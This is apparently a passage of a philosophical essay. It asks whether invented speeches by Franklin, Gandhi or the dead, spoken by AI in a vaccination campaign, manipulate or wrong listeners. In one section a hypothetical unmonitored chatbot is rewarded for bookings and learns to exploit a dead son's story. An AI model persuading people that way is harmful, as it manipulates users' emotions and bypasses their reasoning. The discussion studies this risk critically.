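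The opposing argument starts from the fact that a label corrects a belief, and feelings don't always change when beliefs do. Noggle gives the example of Jack and Jill, who are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is anxious because her employer may soon lay people off. Jack brings this up so that she will be too worried to argue, and gets his way. He hasn't lied or told her anything new, but what he does is still manipulative because her job has nothing to do with the holidays. Noggle borrows from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa the idea that emotions direct attention. An emotion does this properly when it makes the most important thing stand out, and badly when it makes something irrelevant look important.

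So a feeling is a fair means of persuasion only if it fits the facts and bears on the question. Some researchers are suspicious of feeling in general. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, uses emotional framing as an example of influence that works through cues instead of the merits of an argument. Software that flagged all emotional framing would also flag Franklin's genuine passage, in which the emotion is most of what he has to tell other parents.

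Franklin's grief passes both tests. The boy did die, Franklin had put off the inoculation, and the danger of waiting is what the parents have to weigh. But the speech can still stir too much fear. Measles is far less deadly than smallpox was, so if the charity is promoting a measles vaccine, a mother would be right to fear the disease, but not as much as parents feared smallpox in 1736. The script could prevent excessive fear by giving today's risk immediately after the story.

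The mother's reverence for Franklin is more of a problem. It fits the facts, because he deserves admiration for helping to found a country and for his work on electricity, but it has no bearing on side effects. The emotion in the Gandhi speech doesn't even fit the facts. A listener who is moved by "I was wrong, and the children of my ashram paid for it" is admiring a brave change of mind that never took place. People can cry over novels without being wronged, but novelists don't usually want those feelings to influence a decision about medical treatment.

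It is fairer to judge whether a speech is manipulative by what the charity was relying on than by whether somebody in the audience overreacts, which no writer can prevent. Klenk suggests comparing what the speaker did with what the speaker would have done if the aim had been to show people the reasons. Suppose the staff first gave the sentence on safety to a doctor, then moved it to Franklin because test audiences believed him more readily. In that case, the mother's misplaced confidence is what they intended.

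The political theorist Keith Dowding proposed a simpler rule for persuasion in a democracy. Speakers shouldn't appeal to reasons they don't accept or to emotions they don't share. Under this rule, the charity could appeal to Franklin's sorrow for his son, which everyone there may share, but not to his opinion on side effects, since none of them would vaccinate their own children because of it.

Klenk's comparison and Dowding's rule both imply that the labelled speech is fair while Franklin talks about regret but becomes manipulative when he vouches for the vaccine's safety. The label doesn't change either verdict. Giving the sentence about safety back to the doctor would fix the problem and weaken the speech very little.

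The philosopher Shlomo Cohen would treat this as a matter of degree. In a 2025 book he argues that no definition can draw a sharp line around manipulation, and that people use the word when someone seems to be operating another person like a machine. An influence comes closer to this the more it has features such as exploiting a vulnerability, lacking transparency and having effects the person doesn't want. The labelled speech is transparent and has an effect the mother welcomes, but it may still exploit her reverence. On Cohen's view it would be a mild case, much milder than version 2.

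### Marcus Aurelius, small print and a saint

A student who is nervous about an exam asks a chatbot for a pep talk from Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. She knows the chatbot is writing it and she asked for its effect, so the chatbot is respecting her choice. If she has studied, courage is also a fitting response. But if she wants the pep talk because she is about to bet her savings on a horse, courage is the wrong feeling, and anyone who deliberately encouraged it would be manipulating her on Noggle's definition, even though she asked for it. Klenk mentions people who willingly adopt a health assistant that uses manipulative tactics, and he leaves open whether their consent makes this acceptable.

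A label in small print protects the charity much less. Suppose the charity posts the Franklin video with a notice in pale grey letters, shown for one second at the end. Susser and colleagues ask whether people could easily become aware of the influence, and a notice that hardly anyone can read doesn't make that easy. Sunstein's hotel does something similar with its fees. If the designer shrank the notice because a legible one led to fewer bookings, she was also trying to trick people, and the video is as manipulative as version 2. If she merely has poor judgement about type sizes, Noggle would say she didn't manipulate anyone. Klenk might disagree, since he asks whether she cared what parents could learn from the notice.

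The believer is the hardest of these cases. A devout Catholic hears an openly labelled speech in which St Francis urges her to vaccinate her child. Her reverence isn't excessive by her own standards, because she would have a strong reason to obey the saint if he had spoken. But that reason depends entirely on his having spoken, and she knows from the label that he didn't. Unlike Franklin's speech, this one may also put pressure on her. She loses nothing by ignoring a Founding Father, but disobeying a saint may feel like a sin, much as refusing the drug felt to the patient like an offence against his doctor.

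In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein retells a story from the philosopher John Rawls, who served in the Pacific in the Second World War. A Lutheran pastor told the troops that God aimed their bullets at the Japanese and protected them from Japanese ones. Rawls was furious because he assumed the pastor knew this was false. Sunstein thinks the pastor was using Christian doctrine in bad faith to make people feel better. A secular charity that wrote a speech for St Francis would be doing something similar, because it would be relying on an authority it doesn't accept.

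A priest who wrote the same speech for his own parish might sincerely believe that the saint would agree with every word. According to *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Noggle holds that whether an influence is manipulative depends on the norms the influencer endorses, so the priest would not be manipulating anyone. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, ask whether the resulting belief or feeling really is faulty, so they could still count a sincere priest as a manipulator. On Noggle's account, identical words could be manipulative from a charity and innocent from a priest, just as one person can lie with a sentence that another repeats as an honest mistake.

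### Do good intentions matter?

On most of the definitions, the charity's goal of saving children doesn't affect whether it is manipulating people. Noggle's 1996 test is whether a speaker is trying to induce a faulty belief, desire or emotion, whatever the reason. Definitions based on hidden influence also apply when the purpose is kind. Massimo Renzo thinks manipulators turn people's own ability to reason against them, and he includes helpful manipulators. In his view, someone who manipulates a friend for her own good is still imposing an end on her.

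Barnhill is an exception because her definition requires that the person fall short of an ideal in ways "typically not in her self-interest" or likely not to be in her interest at the time. The charity could use this to defend even version 2, because vaccination is good for the family, but the defence is weak. A false belief about who is giving medical advice is typically against a parent's interest, even if it does no harm in this case.

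On Klenk's account, the intention to show people the reasons matters a great deal. An advertising agency that doesn't care about children at all could have this intention even when a charity that cares deeply about them does not.

Sunstein separates whether an act is manipulative from whether it is wrong. "A manipulative act might be good", he writes, giving the example of manipulating one's spouse to reduce a serious risk to her health. *Manipulation* (2025), the summary of a later chapter in his book, adds that well-meant manipulation is still open to objection, certainly if people haven't consented to it. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, goes further and argues that manipulation isn't inherently wrong, even in a way that other considerations could outweigh. He can argue this because his idea of manipulation is broad enough to include easing somebody's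 shyness at a party. The charity therefore can't use its good intentions to deny that it manipulated people, but it can still argue that the manipulation was justified.

### Can a chatbot manipulate without meaning to?

Suppose the chatbot in version 4, whose replies nobody checks, tries different wordings and keeps the ones that lead to the most bookings. After a month, its Franklin tells every hesitant parent about his dead son and describes the empty bed. None of the staff chose this, and it isn't clear that the software can intend anything. Klenk points out that the trickery account doesn't count such cases as manipulation, because it requires an intention to lead people astray.

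In the 2026 revision of his encyclopedia article, Noggle describes several solutions that philosophers have suggested. They could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and deny that the chatbot manipulates anyone. Jessica Pepp and colleagues think that machines can manipulate in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influence. One could also blame the designers for carelessness, even if they meant no harm.

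Some philosophers deny that language models have communicative intentions, while others think the question is still open. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the "intentional stance", which means explaining a system's behaviour as if it had goals, without assuming anything about what it really is. A health charity should be able to judge whether its chatbot is manipulating parents before the question of intentions is settled.

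People may not always need a conscious intention to manipulate someone. The philosopher Kate Manne imagines a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and this seems to be the point of them, but Joan has no conscious wish to do that. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want somebody to do something and to be reckless about the means. If Manne and Baron are right, the charity itself manipulated the parents, by asking for bookings and not caring how the chatbot got them.

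Lawyers can reach a similar result in another way. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes that courts and regulators could attribute an intention to an AI system based on the purposes of its designers, its users or the product itself, or on its foreseeable effects. It concedes that this becomes more complicated when a system acts independently of its designers. For the charity's chatbot, foreseeable effects are the strongest ground, because anyone who rewards software for bookings and has it play a bereaved father can guess that it will learn to talk about his loss.

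Klenk's own solution is to ask what a message is for. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* requires only that an influence be non-accidental, and this includes influence that results from what a system optimises for. The empty bed is in the script because it raised bookings, so its influence is non-accidental, and its function isn't to give parents a reason. In his 2024 paper, Klenk treated chatbots that optimise for influence mainly as a future possibility. Developers now routinely train models towards measurable goals, so a charity could commission such a chatbot today.

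Klenk himself raises the main objection to this solution. A language model produces text because the text is likely, or because people rated similar text highly in training, and never simply to reveal reasons. All generative AI might then be manipulative, including a chatbot that correctly tells a father how common a side effect is. Klenk admits that this conclusion would be useless. His comparison with what a reason-giving speaker would have said helps here too. Such a speaker would also have told the father how common the side effect is, so the chatbot's reply is not manipulative, but would probably have left out the empty bed.

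The charity can't find the problem just by reading transcripts. Klenk observes that "you promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, and the words alone don't show which. To judge Franklin's story about his son, somebody likewise has to know what the charity rewarded the chatbot for. If the charity had rewarded answers that parents could explain correctly a week later, the chatbot might still have told the story, but mainly to parents who hadn't understood the risk of waiting.

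## Whether a good purpose justifies it

A charity that manipulated parents could admit it and still claim to have done the right thing, because a vaccine protects a child equally well however the charity won over the parents. People who reject this defence usually appeal to autonomy, meaning a person's capacity and claim to form beliefs and choices through their own reasoning. Their argument against attributed speech has four premises:

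1. People have a claim to be moved by considerations they could accept as reasons.
2. Attributed speech moves them partly through the sense that the famous figure stands behind the words.
3. The figure doesn't stand behind the words, so listeners would reject this influence if they understood it.
4. A good purpose can't take the place of their consent.

If all four claims are true, the speech wrongs its listeners even when it helps them. Philosophers have disputed each claim or a similar one.

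### A claim to hear reasons

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in *What's Wrong With Lying?*, defends a view close to the first premise. She concentrates on lies told for the listener's own good, since malicious lies are wrong in other ways too. One explanation of why well-meant lies are wrong is that people usually know best what is good for them, so the liar will probably make things worse. Korsgaard finds this weak. If there are facts about what is good for people, there should be experts on those facts, and this explanation wouldn't rule out the experts lying to everyone else. Vaccination is a clear example, because doctors know more about measles than most parents.

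Her preferred explanation, taken from Immanuel Kant, is that people have a right to run their own lives whether or not they are good at it. She compares a lie to stealing a woman's voter registration card and voting in her place. The thief wrongs the woman even if he votes for the candidate she would have chosen. By the same reasoning, the charity would wrong a mother who believed its fake Franklin speech even if an honest leaflet would have persuaded her too.

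The comparison is imperfect because the mother is deciding for her child, and Korsgaard deliberately leaves out lies that protect a third person. A right to run one's own life doesn't include a right to leave a child unprotected. But a bad vote also harms other people, and Korsgaard still thinks nobody may trick a voter, even when the wrong result would be serious. The child's interests may justify a law requiring vaccination, but parents can see such a law, challenge it in court and vote against the politicians who passed it, while they can't contest a trick they haven't noticed.

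Atchison (2013), in *Autonomy, Manipulation, and Respect (for Mortals)*, suggests that people are so imperfectly rational that the usual objection to manipulating them may need rethinking. But the charity's staff are presumably no more rational than the parents, which is a reason to be careful about letting the staff manipulate them. The first premise also allows fitting emotion, such as Franklin's grief, but not an endorsement he never gave.

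### Understanding the influence

The charity could argue that Franklin's name only gets people's attention. This is more plausible than claiming the name has no effect, since the charity would then have no reason to use it. A talking Franklin might draw a bigger crowd than a press officer would, and parents who came out of curiosity could then judge the arguments for themselves. This defence is believable if a presenter has told the parents who wrote the speech, but if they think Franklin wrote it, they will hear the arguments as endorsed by him.

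The label also weakens the claim that listeners would reject the influence if they understood it. Parents who know that Franklin never said the words and stay to listen have had a chance to reject it. The student who asked a chatbot for a pep talk from Marcus Aurelius sought it out. Listeners may still give an admired voice more weight than they would approve of on reflection, but they know enough to correct this.

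Some listeners wouldn't mind being fooled by passed-off speech. A father whose daughter stayed healthy through an outbreak might be glad that the charity had fooled him. Korsgaard's discussion of a false promise suggests how to repair the premise. A man borrows $50 and promises to repay it next week, knowing that he can't. Even if the lender would happily have given him the money, he has wronged her, because she never got to decide whether to make a gift. Passed-off speech likewise gives parents no chance to decide whether an invented witness should influence them. The premise then doesn't depend on guessing how they would react.

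Some philosophers think a lie can be compatible with respect. *Respectful Lying* (2016) argues that lying to an innocent and generally competent person sometimes respects her autonomy. In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler (2012) describe a soldier coming home from Iraq who wants to surprise her husband, so a friend invents a reason to get him to the airport. They think the friend doesn't violate the husband's autonomy, because the friend acts for the husband's sake, isn't correcting a defect in him, and gives him a pleasure that depends on the deception.

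The unlabelled Franklin speech fails at least two of these conditions. The charity passes it off as real because it thinks the parents judge evidence badly, which is the kind of defect Martin and Strudler have in mind. The benefit also doesn't depend on deception, since a vaccine works just as well on a child whose parents know who wrote the speech.

### Does deception destroy autonomy?

The philosopher Sarah Buss challenged the whole argument in a 2005 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks autonomy has relatively little to do with the duty not to manipulate or deceive. Manipulators usually rely on people to make a choice, so they don't take it away. An autonomous person also wouldn't want to be free of all such influence, because romantic love often involves it. As Martin and Strudler restate her first point, people act autonomously if they make the choice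 they see as justified in the circumstances, and deception doesn't prevent them from doing so. By this standard, a mother who believes the fake speech, decides that vaccination is justified and books an appointment has made her own choice.

Martin and Strudler agree with Buss that a false belief doesn't always spoil a choice. Columbus, for example, was wrong about what lay across the Atlantic, but he knew he was gambling. They think a choice becomes less a person's own as her mistake gets deeper, unless the mistake is her own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. They also think trust matters. In Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, Johannes wins Cordelia's love by lying about his feelings and then abandons her. Because she has come to believe whatever he tells her, she has in effect let him make her decisions.

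The charity does less damage than Johannes, because the mother wants a healthy child and gets a vaccine that works, while Cordelia never got the loving man she wanted. The mother is mistaken about who is advising her but not about the treatment. Still, she trusted the charity about something she had no reason to check, and it used that trust to steer her. This weakens her autonomy without destroying it, so Buss is right that "violating autonomy" can be too strong a term for a well-meant deception.

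Buss doesn't conclude that deception is harmless. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, quote her view that a manipulator treats the victim as "a character in his plot" and so fails to treat her as an equal. This would count against version 2, the unlabelled speech, even if the parents' autonomy were untouched, because the staff know who wrote the speech and have hidden this from the parents. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, denies that manipulation is necessarily disrespectful. His view is easy to accept for the harmless social influence that his broad definition includes, but much harder to accept for a forged opinion about a child's medical treatment.

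### Emergencies, incapacity and trivial cases

The claim that a good purpose can't replace consent sounds least convincing in an emergency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and an interrogator who manipulates her into revealing its location. Most people would approve. Some philosophers would say the manipulation is still wrong to some degree, but the lives at stake outweigh the wrong. Others would say it isn't wrong at all in such a case. The difference matters in practice because on the first view the interrogator should still choose an honest method if one would work.

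If measles were spreading through a town and only a fake letter from Franklin would get the children to the clinic that night, many people would forgive the letter. But a charity can usually try something else first, such as a phone call from a local doctor or a free bus to the clinic, especially if its campaign lasts for months.

Weak paternalism means interfering with people for their own good only when they can't properly decide for themselves. Korsgaard allows paternalistic lies in the same cases as force, for example when an adult is severely mentally ill. She also thinks encouraging lies to children about the children's work can be justified, because they build confidence the children will need as adults. But she calls it "cheating" to treat a decision one disagrees with as proof that the person can't decide.

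Most hesitant parents are competent adults. The charity might argue that parents who believe false rumours about vaccines aren't really choosing freely, but the remedy for that is true information, and a fake speech only adds another false belief. Pope, in *A New Normative Defense of Hard Paternalism*, goes further and defends hard paternalism, which overrides even competent people's choices. But he is writing about limits on liberty, which he thinks are justified only if seven conditions all hold.

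False attributions are easier to excuse in trivial cases. If a school puts up a poster in which Franklin tells pupils to wash their hands, the pupils haven't consented to the false attribution, but they have little to complain about. A parent's decision about vaccines isn't trivial, which is why the charity wanted to use Franklin's authority.

### When giving reasons is paternalistic

Tricking parents may disrespect their judgement, but Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that giving people honest reasons sometimes does too. Offering reasons can be paternalistic when the speaker distrusts the listener's ability to judge, conveys this distrust and intrudes on a decision that is the listener's to make. Mitchell and Douglas give the example of a woman who has just learned she is pregnant and isn't sure whether to continue the pregnancy. An acquaintance who immediately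 presents excellent arguments for one option makes it harder for her to think the matter through, and implies that she couldn't manage it alone.

The charity could make the same mistake without inventing a word. A volunteer might read Franklin's genuine passage to a mother an hour after she has given birth, even though the vaccine isn't due for months. The chatbot in version 4 could continue indefinitely, answering every "I'll think about it" with another sound argument.

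On Tsai's account, the charity's reason for choosing Franklin also matters. If the staff think that parents can't follow evidence and will only do what a great man tells them, even the labelled speech comes from distrust of them. Salvian gave much the same reason for writing as "Timothy". If the staff chose Franklin because he had been in the parents' position and regretted waiting, they are treating parents as people who can learn from somebody else's experience.

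*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts Tsai's main claim but argues that such persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. This would give the charity a simple rule to stop when a parent asks it to. But avoiding people altogether can also be an insult. Galley's (2026) dissertation on changing people's moral views, *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats persuasion as an essential way of recognising that others can reason. The charity would also fail to respect the father who distrusts doctors if it assumed he would never listen to evidence and gave up on him.

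### Plato, Kant and Bok on lying for a good cause

Plato's *Republic* (414b–415d) contains the most famous defence of a well-meant falsehood, the "noble lie". Socrates wants the citizens of his ideal city to believe that they all grew inside the earth, their mother, and that a god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers who help them, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. The story is meant to make people defend their land and treat one another as brothers. It also tells the rulers to demote their own children if they contain iron or bronze. The lie itself borrows authority, because Socrates supports this rule with an oracle which foretells that the city will fall if a man of iron or bronze ever guards it.

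Socrates is embarrassed to tell the story, and his companion Glaucon doubts that the first generation would believe it, though their descendants might. Socrates hopes that even the rulers will believe it. If they did, nobody in charge would know it was invented, so nobody would think of replacing it if it began to do harm. Plato also doesn't offer the charity much support, since earlier in the dialogue (389b–c) Socrates compares useful lies to medicines that only doctors should handle, and forbids private citizens to tell them.

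Kant took the opposite view in his 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. The French politician Benjamin Constant had objected to the idea that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether his intended victim is hiding in our house. Constant argued that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant replied that lying is wrong even in this case. He conceded that the lie might not wrong the murderer, but said it wrongs humanity in general, because every lie makes people's statements less believable and weakens the contracts that depend on them.

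Kant also thought that liars are responsible for whatever follows from their lies, even if they couldn't have foreseen it. If the friend has slipped out unnoticed and the lie sends the murderer into the street, where he finds and kills him, the liar shares the blame. Similarly, if a child had a rare bad reaction to a vaccine, the charity would be more to blame if a fake Franklin had told the mother it was safe than if a doctor had explained the risk.

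Few people accept Kant's conclusion about the murderer, but the charity can't rely on Constant, because the parents aren't planning a crime and have done nothing to lose their right to the truth. If the charity argued that the truth about the speech would injure children whose parents then stayed at home, anyone could use the same argument to withhold any truth that might lead someone to choose badly. Kant was also discussing people who can't avoid answering yes or no, whereas nobody is forcing the charity to say anything in Franklin's name.

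In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok offers a more practical test, which is whether the liar could defend the deception in public to reasonable people, including those it would deceive. She says would-be liars must first look for an honest alternative. They also can't rely on their own consciences, because people easily convince themselves that their lies are harmless and kind.

The charity would have to tell a parents' meeting, "We invented this speech because you wouldn't have listened to us." Some parents might forgive it, particularly if they had seen a child seriously ill. But the test also covers people like the mother who had already decided to vaccinate and now wonders what else the charity has made up. The airport surprise passes the test easily, since the husband would laugh about it on the way home.

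### Counting the lives

Consequentialists judge an act by its results, and their best argument for the lie is that it would save children. Vaccination prevents millions of deaths a year, and vaccinated children also help protect babies too young for the vaccine. A parent who wrongly believes that Franklin gave a speech is harmed far less than a child who dies of measles. On this view, a charity that refuses to lie puts its own honesty ahead of a child's life.

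A fair calculation has to compare the lie with the best honest campaign, not with doing nothing. Suppose that 100,000 hesitant parents see the speech, and that passing it off as real persuades an extra 2% of them compared with the labelled version, so 2,000 more children are vaccinated. (These figures are invented.) Suppose also that if the truth comes out, a million parents hear about it and 1% of them refuse a vaccine they would otherwise have accepted, leaving 10,000 children unvaccinated. The lie then does more harm than good, on average, if the chance of discovery is greater than 2,000 ÷ 10,000, or 20%.

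If both groups of children face the same risk, the deadliness of the disease doesn't affect this threshold, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. The charity can't defend the lie just by citing how many children measles kills. It needs to know how much more the lie would achieve than an honest message, how likely it is to be discovered and how many parents would then turn against the vaccine. But if only 100,000 parents heard about the fake, the loss would be 1,000 children, and the lie would be worth telling even if discovery were certain. Nobody has measured these quantities for a speech like this one, so a consequentialist should be less confident than either side usually is.

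The risk of discovery also grows as charities repeat the trick. If each fake has an independent 5% chance of being exposed, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten will be. Discovery can come much sooner than it did for the Chief Seattle letter, since parents can look up Franklin's speech while it is still playing.

In a real case from 2011, the CIA hid its role in a hepatitis B vaccination drive in Abbottabad, Pakistan, which it used as cover for its search for Osama bin Laden. After the press exposed the scheme, vaccination fell in parts of the country. The CIA was hunting a terrorist, not trying to protect children, so parents had more reason to be angry than they would have with the charity. Even so, families also stayed away from vaccines that had nothing to do with the CIA.

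Discovery would also make Franklin's real words less credible. A mother who learned that the charity had invented a speech by Franklin about his son's death would probably doubt the genuine passage, which serves the charity's purpose better than anything else he left.

A lie that nobody discovers avoids most of these harms, though a parent who believed it may trust the next fake speech more easily. Thomas Hill, in *Autonomy and benevolent lies*, asks why a lie can still seem objectionable when it breaks no promise and nobody expects it to do harm. His answer, as summarised in *A Time to Lie* (2011), is that respecting people's autonomy involves giving them a realistic picture of their situation. A strict consequentialist would object to withholding that picture only if doing so made somebody's life worse.

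### Who decides which causes are good?

A charity that defends its lie as prosocial relies on a rule that people may pass off invented speeches as real when the cause is good. People can only apply that rule using their own beliefs about which causes are good, and the charity's opponents can do the same. A group that sincerely thinks vaccines injure children could publish a fake letter in which Franklin thanks God that he waited, and believe it was saving lives. If both fakes circulated, a parent's idea of what Franklin believed would depend on which group reached her first. An AI company that adopted the rule would apply its own view of good causes across millions of conversations.

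The charity could suggest limiting the rule to matters of settled fact. It would permit a fake Franklin on the safety of the measles vaccine but not a fake Martin Luther King on tax policy. This would exclude most political causes, but somebody would still have to decide what is settled. In 1913 Gandhi could cite English opponents of vaccination who thought the matter was far from settled. Even when people agree that a vaccine is safe, a government still has to decide whether schools may turn away unvaccinated children. The fake Franklin speech would also break the rule, because it is a settled fact that Franklin never said anything about a measles vaccine.

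Another suggestion is to let only a trusted public body use such speeches, much as Plato allowed only rulers to lie. Korsgaard gives a reason to be uneasy about this. She imagines research showing that a panel of experts would choose better rulers than voters do. Most people would hope the research was wrong, which suggests they care about who makes a decision as well as how good it is.

A government's good intentions don't remove the risk either. The political theorist Corey Brettschneider argues that a democratic state should permit hateful opinions but try to persuade citizens of its own founding principles. Fox (2016) replies that Brettschneider isn't sensitive enough to the dangers of non-rational persuasion. *A trust-based argument against paternalism* examines the idea that a government's paternalism is justified only if people trust it. If so, a health ministry that faked historical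 speeches would be undermining the trust it needs to justify its paternalism.

Bok would allow the public to agree to some deceptive practices in advance, after open debate. Drivers accept unmarked police cars on roughly these terms. But unmarked cars still catch speeding drivers when everyone knows they exist, whereas a fake speech by Franklin would lose most of its force once parents knew that health campaigns invented such speeches. A speech labelled as invented doesn't have this problem. If a group that opposes vaccines presents its own labelled Franklin speech, parents can compare the two and ask each side what he actually wrote.

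## What is owed to the person who is made to speak

A clear label protects the parents at the charity's meeting but not Gandhi, who still appears on a screen recommending a practice he refused to recommend. Many people would say the charity has wronged him, though it is hard to explain how anyone can wrong a man who died in 1948 and no longer exists.

### Can anyone harm the dead?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't be bad for us, because while we exist it hasn't come, and once it has come we no longer exist. The same reasoning seems to apply to whatever happens after we die. A speech an AI system writes in Gandhi's voice today can't hurt his feelings or lose him a friend.

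The American philosopher Joel Feinberg replied in *Harm to Others* (1984) that people can suffer harm without feeling it. He defined harm as a setback to someone's interests, the things that person has a stake in. Neighbours who spread a lie about a woman damage her good name even if she never hears of it. Feinberg also distinguished getting what one wants from feeling satisfied about it. A novelist who wants her last book published gets what she wanted if it comes out a year after her funeral, though she can't enjoy it. Events after a person's death can still fulfil or defeat many of the things that person wanted.

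A corpse has no interests, which leaves the question of who suffers the setback. Feinberg took his answer from George Pitcher's *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984). Pitcher thought the victim of a posthumous slander is the man as he was when alive. The slander makes it true that he was building a reputation he would lose, but it doesn't reach back in time to hurt him. Pitcher gave the example of a president in office. If the world blew up during the next president's term, the current one would already be the second to last, though nobody could know it yet. Similarly, it may already have been true of Gandhi in 1930 that others would one day turn his refusal into an endorsement.

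Critics find it strange to call something a harm when it changes no moment of the person's life. Joan Callahan argued in *On Harming the Dead* (1987) that we can explain our duties concerning the dead without supposing that anyone can harm them. For example, people have good reason to honour wills because the heirs have claims and because the living want to know that others will honour their own wills. On this view, the victims of a fake Gandhi speech are his descendants, his followers and anyone who wants to know what he thought.

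Both sides can condemn the fake speech, because it deceives living people. They disagree more about the labelled speech. If only the living can be harmed, a speech that fools and offends nobody has no victim, but if Pitcher is right, it may still have one. Gandhi told his friends he would not encourage vaccination, and a labelled speech that persuades parents to vaccinate their children uses his influence to encourage it.

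Franklin has much less to complain about. He wrote about his son to persuade other parents, so an honest speech that gets children vaccinated advances his own aim. He might not have minded the method either. He published hoaxes throughout his life, and a few weeks before he died he invented a speech in which an Algerian official defends enslaving Christians, to ridicule a congressman who had defended American slavery. But he also printed the risks of inoculation, so he could reasonably object to a script that called a vaccine perfectly safe.

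The charity would have a weak argument if it said that a speech for vaccination serves Gandhi's deeper interests because he also cared about truth and about the children of his ashram. Nearly everyone wants to be right and wants children to live, so a writer could use the same argument to make any dead person endorse whatever the writer believes. Gandhi had both interests in 1930 and still refused.

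Even if the dead have interests, Gandhi's interest in how people use his name may count for little against a child's life. The charity rarely has to choose between them, though, because it can use Franklin, a doctor or a living parent.

### Joaquin Oliver's message

In 2020 the campaign group Change the Ref released a video featuring an AI-made likeness of Joaquin Oliver, a teenager who died in the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida. His parents, who founded the group, introduce the video. The likeness then says that the November election would have been his first, and asks viewers to vote in his place for politicians who will curb gun violence. An AI version of Oliver has also spoken to journalists and members of Congress, according to Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression* (2025).

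Text in the video told viewers that the parents had used AI to bring their son back. Daniel Walden, in The New Atlantis' *The Speech of the Dead* (2023), argues that viewers still feel like victims of a hoax, because the video is meant to carry an authority that only Oliver could give it. He also compares it to grave-robbing and thinks it exploits the wounds that a death leaves in the living. He finds a similar concern in the Bible, which forbids consulting the dead. When the witch of Endor calls up the prophet Samuel for King Saul, she is terrified to see him, and Walden takes this as a hint that she was a fraud who had never raised anyone before. On that reading, the ban would protect grieving people from swindlers.

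Walden mainly objects that the video forces Oliver into a dispute among the living. Walden argues that because Oliver is dead, the fight against gun violence is "not his but ours". Feinberg would disagree, since a murdered boy could well have had an interest in whether other children die as he did. If Walden is right that the dead have no stake in our disputes, it is also harder to say that the video wronged Oliver, and the objection has to be about how the living should treat their dead.

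In his essay, he argues that the words people spoke in life should remain final. This allows campaigners to keep quoting the dead, but not to invent speeches for them, even labeled ones. Oliver's parents could partly meet this objection by showing viewers anything their son had written or said about guns.

Consent is also a problem. Index on Censorship points out that the technology didn't exist when Oliver died, so he never had the chance to accept or refuse. It also warns that a chatbot of a dead person may carry the content rules of the underlying model, which could water down that person's views. This could easily happen to Gandhi, because a model trained to give sound medical advice might soften his opposition to vaccines without anyone asking it to. Parents would then get better medical advice but a less accurate account of what he believed.

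Divon and Pentzold, who collected 50 cases of AI "resurrection", call the use of the dead "spectral labor". They mean that dead people become involuntary sources of data, likeness and emotion, which others extract, circulate and make money from. The term best suits the concert business. For example, *Postmortem Privacy*, an American law review article, mentions a hologram tour of the singer Roy Orbison, who died in 1988. The term fits Oliver's parents poorly because they wanted votes rather than money.

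The word "labor" also needs some care, because the dead did their work while they were alive. Others now profit from that work, as publishers of Franklin's *Autobiography* do, but an AI company can also keep producing new work under a dead person's name. If the charity's talking Franklin proved good at raising donations, the charity would have a reason to keep inventing things for him to say.

### False memories of the dead

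The philosopher Helena Ward describes a harm that would matter even if Epicurus were right. Her paper *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion* (*Philosophy & Technology*, November 2026), which SmarterArticles (2026) summarises in *The Dead Did Not Say That*, is about chatbots that simulate people who have died. Mnemonic distortion happens when a chatbot's misrepresentations enter a user's memory of the dead person, so that part of what she later thinks of him comes from the software.

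Ward accepts that human memory is unreliable, and that hearing a sister's version of events can change how someone remembers a parent. She thinks chatbots add a special risk because they present facts, guesses and inventions in the same voice and on the same screen. She compares this to reading a biography of an author the reader knows well. The familiar parts are correct, so the reader trusts the new parts too, and nothing on the page shows which of those are invented. Even if a woman wants only comfort, asking her simulated father about today's news will leave her with a belief about what he would have thought, which a photograph could not give her.

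For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to simulations of the dead for at least a month. One participant chose to let a father's harsher traits fade. Another showed a chatbot of her grandmother a photograph, and it replied that the day had been windy and that she had wrapped her scarf around her grandmother's neck. The participant couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the software had invented it, and she had nobody left to ask. Li and Lan found their participants in online communities about digital mourning, so the study shows that such confusion happens but not how common it is.

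No parent at the charity's meeting remembers Franklin, but they have an impression of him. The chatbot in version 4 could distort it in the way Ward describes, because the true story of his son would make whatever the software added more believable. Ward says the risk depends on design, so the charity could reduce it by having the chatbot show Franklin's own sentences in quotation marks, with the page they come from, and give everything else in a narrator's voice. The chatbot would be less convincing as Franklin, but parents would know which words were his.

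### Remembrance and honest fiction

Defenders of such voices say that people have always spoken for the dead, at funerals and on the stage. When Cicero played Appius Claudius, the jury knew it was a performance, and it has not changed anyone's idea of the real Appius's opinions. A family that has a grandfather's avatar tell his old stories at a wedding may be remembering him in much the same spirit as one that reads out his letters. *Multi-stakeholder perspectives on governing innovation in the digital afterlife* (2026) takes account of these different motives and proposes that rules for digital re-creations should be proportionate to their purpose, respect the dignity of the dead and protect vulnerable users, such as children and the bereaved.

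The public can be sympathetic too. In 2021 the Israeli campaign "Listen to My Voice" used deepfakes of women murdered by their partners to describe the abuse they had suffered. *The Ethical Implications of Prosocial Synthetic Resuscitation* (2025) analysed viewers' comments on the campaign. Most commenters supported the use of deepfakes because they thought the cause was important and the message was powerful. Some were torn between the good the videos might do and the autonomy of the women, who could no longer give or refuse consent.

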